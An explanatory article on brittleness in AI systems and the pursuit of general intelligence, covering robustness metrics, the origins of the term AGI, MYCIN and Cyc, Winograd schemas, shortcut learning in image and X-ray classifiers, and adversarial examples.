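# Brittle AI and the quest for general intelligence that thinks like humans

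## What brittleness and general intelligence mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle when it performs well on familiar cases but fails sharply after a change that a competent person would handle easily. Researchers have complained of brittleness since the days of rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections in the 1970s. Many see it as a reason to want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do or learn the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can.

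*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows this pattern in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The researchers gave the model a V-shaped graph and asked whether the function was differentiable at x = 0, which it is unless the point of the V is there. GPT-4o answered correctly when the V was at the origin. When the researchers moved the V sideways, the model tended to still place the point at x = 0, and so gave the wrong answer. It failed on seven of eight further shifted graphs, and asking again about the same graph seldom helped. Anyone who can answer for the first graph can answer for the others by looking at where the point is.

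In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (AI Magazine, 2021), the engineer Mary Cummings calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples come from the speech and vision systems of the time. One program understood a New Yorker but failed on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Driverless cars lost lane markings under partial snow and could not read a traffic sign with a branch across it. A human driver sees the visible parts of a lane marking and infers the rest from experience.

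"A narrow set of assumptions" is a loose standard on its own, because every system and every person fails somewhere. The comparison with a competent person makes it stricter. In his glossary entry *brittleness*, Alan Dix adds that a brittle system breaks down dramatically when its input is only slightly unexpected. He lists three sources of the hidden assumptions: a very restricted field of expertise, a designer's guess about users (such as that they speak grammatically), and a limited range of examples to learn from.

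Two other kinds of failure look similar to brittleness in a score. A model that misreads every graph, shifted or not, is weak at graphs. A model that slips now and then, but gets the same question right on the next attempt, is making occasional errors. A puzzle that spread online in early 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested 53 models on it for Opper, a company that provides access to them. In a forum post, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, Wunderlich reported that 11 correctly chose driving on a single run, and that only five of those did so consistently over ten more. GPT-5 was inconsistent, answering correctly seven times in ten. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong every time, which could be brittleness or plain weakness.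 Showing that a model is brittle requires a second version of the problem that it solves.

### Measuring the gap

Average accuracy, A, is the share of the original problems that a system solves. Worst-case accuracy, W, is the share that it solves under every harmless variation the testers try, the original included. The gap, A − W, is the share of problems that the system solves as first written and loses under some variation. For N problems, let c(i, j) be 1 if the system answers problem i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it does not, with wording 1 as the original. Then:

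A = (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, 1)

W = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

The minimum is 1 only when every wording succeeds, so W cannot exceed A. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024), a paper on rewording questions for language models, describes the same two quantities.

If a system is tested on 100 problems in five wordings each, and solves 90 as first written and 70 in all five wordings, then A is 90%, W is 70% and the gap is 20 points. Someone could instead average over all 500 answers. The 70 problems solved in every wording contribute 350 correct answers. If the other 20 problems solved as first written each fail in just one rewording, they contribute 80, and if the remaining ten fail in every wording, they contribute none. The average is then 430 out of 500, or 86%. Rewording seems to lower the score by about four points, even though one problem in five is solved as first written and fails when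 reworded. If the ten problems that failed as first written all succeed in their other four wordings, the average rises to 94%, above the original score, and the gap is still 20 points.

Ratios of averages have the same limitation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI that carries out tasks over many steps, scores robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a ceiling of 1. In the 94% case, the four new wordings average 95% against the original 90%, so the score is a perfect 1. But the paper's wider scheme separates consistency (whether the same task comes out the same way when run again) from robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change), and both from capability. The paper points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that always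 fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

Random errors also lower W, even when wording has no effect. A system that gets any question right 98% of the time, with random errors whatever the wording, would pass all five wordings of a problem only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). That is a gap of nearly eight points with no brittleness, and with ten wordings it would be about 16 points. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many variations went into it and how results vary when the same wording is run twice.

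Zou and colleagues wrote 501 questions as small programs and generated ten variants of each. GPT-4o averaged 63.7% over all the variants but got all ten right for only 34.7% of the questions. When they repeated questions without changing anything, 94.1% of its answers matched its first ones. For 21.8% of the questions, it solved some variants and failed others on every repeat, which is hard to attribute to chance. Twenty students averaged 77.3% on a set with only two variants per question, so there is no human worst-case score over ten variants to compare with the model's. It is plausible that such variations give people no trouble with the V-shaped graph, but the study did not test this across all the questions.

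Whether a model counts as brittle depends on which changes to a question are considered harmless. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that a change leave the expected answer the same and remove nothing the solver needs. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and experts checked the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. DynaMath is looser. Its variants change numbers and shapes, so the right answer may change too, but the method of solving stays the same.

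Romanou and colleagues also offer a way to split weakness from brittleness in a single score. Mark each answer 1 or 0 and take the variance of all the marks, that is, how much they spread. Part of the spread comes from some problems being harder than others in every wording. The rest comes from the same problem flipping between right and wrong as the wording changes. Their brittleness score is the flipping part as a fraction of the total:

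brittleness score = V(prompt) / [V(item) + V(prompt)]

In the 86% case above, the item part is 0.0884 and the prompt part is 0.0320, which gives a score of about 27%. A system that fails on the same 14 problems in every wording also averages 86%, but its score is zero because it is weak on those problems, not brittle. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so random slips count as flips, and they therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound.

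### The systems in question

Most of the AI systems that people now call brittle are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to fit a large collection of examples, called the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and what the system encounters in use. For example, a system trained only on pictures of roads on clear days faces a distribution shift when it snows. Distribution shift often causes brittleness, but the two are distinct, because some shifts would make a person fail too, and a good system still works well under others.

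A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is usually trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model also trained with reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before it answers.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and observing the results. The software around it, called a harness, passes the model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Agents can be brittle in more ways than a model that only answers questions. Rabanser and colleagues mention agents that fail because a database returns its columns differently, or because a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

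### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or surpass the brain in speed and complexity, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do a person's work in almost any industrial or military operation. They might imitate the brain but did not have to, and they did not have to be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, or planning a battle.

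The phrase became popular by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that the objection to "Real AI" was that narrow AI, meaning a system for one task or domain, is real AI too. The existing alternative, "strong AI", was a problem because it implied that all other AI was weak, even the chess champion Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine running the right program would really have a mind. Goertzel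 was not fully happy with "general" either, since no real system will be good at every kind of problem.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's 2023 definition, one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a machine to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet ties intelligence to how efficiently a system learns new skills. At the permissive end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified, because they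 could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

These thresholds differ enough that one machine can pass some and fail others, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) discusses the announcement alongside the charter's wording about economically valuable work. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes from another outlet. He also noted that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it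 once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Two weeks later, George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, but that AI still lacked essential faculties by others. Both can be true, so an announcement that AGI has arrived conveys very little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

### Three questions that run together

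Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI performs as well as people, whether it does so across as wide a range of tasks, and whether it works the same way.

An AI system can perform well on a narrow range of tasks or poorly on a wide one. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, rates performance and range separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes the framework's performance levels. An "Emerging" system is about level with an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th,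 and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a virtuoso, but a narrow one. The framework classes range only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and prefer five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

General intelligence is hard to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, says that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Brittleness makes this harder, because a system can match people on one task and fall well behind them on another, and most published comparisons give only an average.

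Most definitions of AGI deliberately leave out the third question, whether AI works as people do. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and set aside the processes behind it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, and Gubrud did the same in 1997. A calculator, for example, can beat anyone at long division without working the way a person does. Even so, people often confuse this question with the others. When chatbots told users to walk to the car wash, sceptics took it as confirmation that AI "isn't so intelligent after all", according to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*. A wrong answer is direct evidence about performance but weaker evidence about process, since people also give wrong answers. A system that answered correctly however a question was worded might still be doing something quite unlike human thought.

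## Why brittle expert systems led researchers to seek generality

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to one case at a time. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford, covered meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Its successes and blunders became standard examples in the argument that AI would have to be general.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

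In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the AI pioneer John McCarthy describes a MYCIN consultation. The program asked for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. It printed whole sentences, but the doctor typed only single words or standard phrases, so MYCIN never had to interpret ordinary English.

Suppose a laboratory has grown bacteria from a patient's blood and the program has to identify them. It works backwards from that goal. It searches for rules whose conclusions name an organism, checks their conditions against the facts it already has, and asks the doctor for any fact that is missing. One well-known rule runs roughly like this:

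*If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain dye), and it is round, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number that an expert attached to the rule. Certainty factors run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and are not probabilities. Say the doctor is certain of the dye result and the shape (1.0 each) but only fairly sure about the chains (0.8). The conditions together count as no more certain than the weakest of them, and the program multiplies that figure by the rule's own factor:

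0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If another rule also points to streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.4, it closes 40% of the remaining distance to 1:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74

Other rules then choose antibiotics for the organisms with enough support. According to McCarthy, MYCIN used in this way scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease working under the same conditions.

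### The cholera example

McCarthy reports that when someone entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through diarrhoea and fluid loss.

MYCIN's rules for matching the drug to the bacterium were sound, but the program lacked other concepts it needed. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Although it collected facts about the current patient, it could not compare two patients. It therefore could not infer that a treatment is pointless if the patient dies first.

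MYCIN failed more safely when a doctor named a bacterium it had no entry for, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, an illness researchers understood only after the program was finished. It replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere. The cholera advice came with no such warning. McCarthy's definition of "brittle" covers both cases. He wrote that such programs are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits.

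He did not think the cholera advice would necessarily hurt anyone, since a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. MYCIN worked without common sense as long as its user had some. Its builders could have added a rule about giving fluids for cholera, but that would have fixed only the one case somebody had already noticed.

### From brittleness to generality

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum turned such failures into an argument for broad machine knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Feigenbaum had helped to create expert systems, so this was criticism from the inside. The argument has four steps:

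1. An expert system is competent because of specific knowledge about its domain, and its competence ends where that knowledge ends.
2. The world keeps producing cases that the system's builders did not foresee.
3. People cope with such cases by falling back on more general knowledge, or by drawing an analogy with something they know from another field.
4. A machine that is to cope with them needs general knowledge and analogy too.

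The best evidence that competence depends on specific knowledge comes from Dendral, an earlier program of Feigenbaum's that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, geometry alone allowed nearly 43 million structures. Rules about chemical bonds and mass spectra cut the number to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement cut it to one. Without those rules, the program would be left with little more than a hopeless search. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. Their best-known illustration is an invented skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in an old car with reddish spots, but MYCIN's cholera advice was a real failure of this kind.

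How often unforeseen cases arise depends on where a system is used. Chess never introduces a new kind of piece, and Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, accept that brittleness may not matter much for a program that deals only with a chessboard. Many businesses used expert systems in similarly restricted settings. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves counted thousands of these systems in fields such as geology and finance, and the computer maker DEC had been using one since 1981. They also listed jobs for which broad knowledge would be useless or even harmful, including any job that an adequate algorithm already does.

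A system can be useful without being general if someone can judge which cases belong in its domain and keep it there. McCarthy's 1983 draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* argues that many useful programs need little common sense, but that until they have some, a person must use their own to decide whether a program fits the situation. This works in a clinic, where a doctor is at the keyboard. It works much less well for a self-driving car on a public road, where nobody can list in advance what might turn up and there may be no time to hand over control.

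To illustrate how people cope with unfamiliar problems, Lenat and Feigenbaum described an engineer with a faulty circuit of a kind she has not seen before. She can apply general electronics, think of current as water and look for leaks, switch the device off and on, or recall the last time her car broke down. They also imagined a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still cut large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if they had never considered such a hole. A typical scheduling program has only one level of detail built in and cannot make that adjustment. These are plausible stories, not experiments, and Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that people's competence also declines outside what they know, though later and more gradually.

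The argument's final step is the weakest. A program might avoid the worst failures by detecting that a case lies outside its domain and calling for help, which would address half of McCarthy's complaint. Even if a machine does need breadth, it could acquire it differently from people. Breadth of knowledge is also only part of what later writers meant by AGI, and the argument gives no reason to think that a machine must match people at every job or think as they do. Lenat and Feigenbaum were fairly open about how much they were assuming. They called the claim about breadth a "hypothesis" because it had less hard evidence behind it than the claim about specific knowledge, which they called a "principle".

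### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented it in *CYC* as a cure for brittleness.

Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, were designed to discover new concepts for themselves. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and it produced many surprises, but both programs eventually stalled. Lenat concluded that they had started with too little knowledge, because a learner builds on what it already knows. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore planned three stages: write a large body of knowledge by hand, let the system learn more by reading, and finally let it make discoveries. They expected to need under a million "frames", or entries for concepts, an estimate based partly on Marvin Minsky's guess that a person stores about four new things an hour from birth to adulthood.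 They expected the work to take 200 person-years over roughly a decade and cost about $50 million.

The staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts on the page than for what the author had assumed every reader knew. For example, if they read that coke is consumed to turn ore into metal, they would record that coke and ore must both be worth less than metal.

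In a 1995 progress report, also titled *CYC*, Lenat explains how the system stored and used this knowledge. It stored knowledge as assertions in a formal logical language. One assertion was that a person has to be awake to eat, and another was that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Nearly every assertion was true only by default, so it could have exceptions. For example, you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, but you can't see their noses in the dark, and you can see a heart during heart surgery.

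To handle such exceptions, Cyc put each assertion into one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. One context might assume adequate light and healthy, sighted adults; another might assume total darkness, where nobody can see. The two sets of assertions do not clash, because when the system moves an assertion from one context to another, it must also bring any assumptions the two do not share.

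Lenat also dropped certainty factors of the kind MYCIN used, except where real statistics existed. If dozens of people invented numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, they would soon be adjusting the fourth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead gathered arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them, using assertions such as "A is less likely than B". The spotted car's spots would count as an argument for measles. If Cyc's knowledge base also included the facts that only living things catch diseases and that cars are not alive, Cyc would have a stronger argument against. Because its language was so expressive, Cyc could not guarantee to find every conclusion that followed from its knowledge base.

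By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. Prototypes could catch database errors, such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of birth. Lenat thought the system was nearly ready to start learning from text and had high hopes for the following ten years.

By 2016, a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's knowledge commercially. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies from requests typed in ordinary English. New medical information had to be added to Cyc for the project, much as it would have been to a conventional expert system. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is four times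 the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987, yet Cyc never began the self-driven learning that the labour was meant to set off.

Cyc's failure does not refute the case for breadth. The project may have failed because 30 million assertions were too few, because writing them by hand was the wrong method, or because stored facts are the wrong thing to collect.

### Rules that compete and recombine

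John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had a different remedy. His 1986 paper "Escaping Brittleness" appeared in a collection on machine learning. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Escaping Brittleness*, he saw brittleness as built into the rule-based approach. Experts write rules for the situations they foresee, so Holland wanted a system that could replace its own rules.

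In his design, called a classifier system, each rule has a condition, an action, and a number for its strength. When several rules match the situation, they bid to act. Stronger rules bid more, and so do more specific ones, so a precise rule can override a general one where it applies. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules that set up its opportunity, and a rule that is active when the system succeeds receives a reward from outside. Over many runs, credit passes back to rules that acted early and helped only indirectly.

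New rules come from a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on breeding. Each rule's condition is a string in which 1 means a feature is present, 0 means it is absent and # means it does not matter. The system picks two strong rules, say 11#0 and 0#01, cuts both in the middle and swaps the ends, which gives 1101 and 0##0. These new rules replace weak ones and have to build up their own strength.

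If a change in the surroundings makes old rules fail, they lose strength and others take over, with no engineer involved. General rules with # in many places also give the system something to fall back on, rather like Lenat's general knowledge. But the system has to fail repeatedly before it adapts, which with cholera would mean patients dying, and it needs a reward that differs between success and failure. Long chains of rules also proved hard to maintain, because credit took so many runs to reach the early ones. Classifier systems became a research field, but none acquired the everyday knowledge that Cyc was meant to have. Holland's lasting contribution to this debate was the idea that a system should get its generality by learning.

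### Are facts enough?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that Cyc was based on the wrong picture of knowledge. In "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", a 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, he accused them of jumping from broad intuitions to an engineering plan without working out what knowledge and meaning are. For Smith, what a representation means depends on how someone uses it and in what circumstances. You learn something from "The shop is closed now" only if you know which shop is meant and what time it is, and people know such things because they are there, taking part in the situation. Hubert Dreyfus had long made a related objection, that human skill does not consist of stored facts.

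Cyc's contexts partly address this problem. Lenat described temporary contexts for a single point in a conversation, in which words such as "now" and "it" have a definite meaning. But someone or something still has to pick the right context, and a system that receives only typed sentences has little information for making that choice.

Brachman and Levesque made this point three decades later, though with more sympathy for Cyc, whose facts they expected to remain useful. They define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching practical goals. Telling someone to use common sense means asking them to let what they already know affect what they do next, rather than to recite facts. In their view, systems such as Cyc worked like calculators for facts, in that a user supplied the axioms and pressed the button, and only the user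 knew the goals and the situation.

Brachman and Levesque also asked when people use common sense. Much of a person's day is routine, and in their account common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts that routine, suggesting a quick explanation or a next move. If that fails, slower analysis follows. A machine would need some way to notice the interruption, find the relevant knowledge and give up on an approach that was not working. Brachman and Levesque did not say how to build such a machine. They called for a new science of common sense, and how to test for common sense was one of its open questions.

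### The Winograd schemas

Levesque had proposed a test himself in 2011, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. Lenat had used such a pair to explain why computers needed Cyc. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar does not determine which group is meant, and Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not either. Knowing a few facts about police and demonstrators would make the question trivial.

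For some years, Winograd schemas remained difficult for computers. The best program in a 2016 contest answered only 58% correctly. Language models then outperformed every hand-built approach. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a model with additional training on similar problems answered about 90% of the original schemas correctly. In 2020, OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-3 without any such training.

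Nobody had given these models a list of facts about demonstrators. Lenat had been right that the task needs a lot of background knowledge, but a network trained on enough text can pick up much of it from the "white space" that his staff had tried to fill by hand. He and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of researchers looking for an elegant shortcut, but on this test, at least, a big enough network succeeded.

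High scores could also come from memorized answers, since OpenAI found 132 of the 273 schemas in the training text. But GPT-3 scored only slightly lower on the schemas with no such overlap, so memorization explains little of its result. Loose association is a more serious worry. In "The racecar zoomed past the school bus because it was going so fast", a system can choose the racecar as the referent of "it" simply because racecars are associated with speed. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021, giving credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, which is a small version of worst-case accuracy. Without task-specific training, popular models of the time did no better than chance. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a high average on single sentences was weaker evidence of common sense than it had seemed.

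Even a perfect score would demonstrate only part of what Brachman and Levesque meant. The question in a schema indicates what knowledge is needed to answer it, while the car wash puzzle gives no such indication. Most of the models that failed the puzzle could presumably have stated that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, but they did not apply that fact when choosing between walking and driving.

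## Image classifiers and game players that fail on altered inputs

Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to foresee each case and write a rule for it, as MYCIN's builders did. But they fail in other ways, because they can learn to rely on any feature that lowers the error on the training data, even one unrelated to the task.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to tell them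 apart by position.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours the rule the researchers intended. An ordinary test does not reveal the problem, because test pictures usually come from the same pool as the training pictures and share their coincidences. Which rules a network can use also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, could not have used position in this case, though it could still have counted white pixels.

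Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut with higher stakes in a network they trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured how likely the network was to rate a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

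About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% at NIH. Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. On Mount Sinai X-rays alone, the pneumonia detector scored 0.805, and on NIH X-rays alone 0.733. So the 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia, and it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it had trained on.

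A further experiment suggests that the shortcut can also worsen performance at an unfamiliar hospital. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 at the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned to recognise hospitals at the expense of disease.

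Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network meant to detect collapsed lungs might learn to detect the tubes instead. It could pass tests at hospitals everywhere and still miss collapsed lungs in new patients, who have no tube yet.

In 2023, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reported that four standard networks did well on a public set of children's X-rays from Guangzhou but worse on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan X-rays. The Hainan hospital had its own procedure for confirming the diagnosis, which may explain part of the difference.

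### The same test with new photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested about the smallest distribution shift they could arrange, in contrast to the large shift that occurs when a model moves to another hospital. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years researchers measured progress in computer vision by accuracy on its test images. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new test images by the original method, using the same website, a similar period, and the same instructions for the people checking the labels.

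Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which cancelled roughly five years of progress. An obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

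new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, a slightly smaller drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

A model's lower score on a new test is evidence of brittleness only if people don't find the test harder too. Vaishaal Shankar, one of the four researchers, and other colleagues compared people with models in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Their trained human labellers did about equally well on both sets, while the models did worse on the new one.

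More varied training data has since narrowed the gap. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It scored 76% on the old ImageNet test, the same as a standard classifier, and 70% on the new one, where the classifier scored 64%. *LAION-C* (2025) used distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data, and compared the models with 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. However, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that machines had overtaken people on some kinds of image noise but still made systematically different errors.

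### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a system gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel's value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change, so every pixel value changes by the same small amount in the direction that makes the answer worse. In the best-known example, a network classified a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value had changed by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

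The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either +1 or −1. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together they move it by

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

No input has changed by more than 0.01. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.3 (0.01 × √1,000). This is why classifiers can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size. The effect grows with the number of inputs, and a small colour photograph, 224 pixels square, has about 150,000 inputs.

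Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy usually do not lie in the same region where the network's output is a straight-line function of the input. The output also bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sum above still explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but deep networks do not follow it exactly.

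It also leaves open why a network should respond to such patterns at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns carry real information, which people cannot see. They tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
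2. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although anyone looking at it would still see a dog.
3. They did the same across the training set, choosing the new category at random each time, and trained a fresh network on the result.
4. They tested the fresh network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The fresh network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person. The faint "cat" patterns must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats. Because some visible information might have leaked into the new labels, the researchers also tested a second version in which they always gave dogs the same wrong label, and likewise for every other category. Visible features would then point the network to the wrong answer, but it still got 43.7% right.

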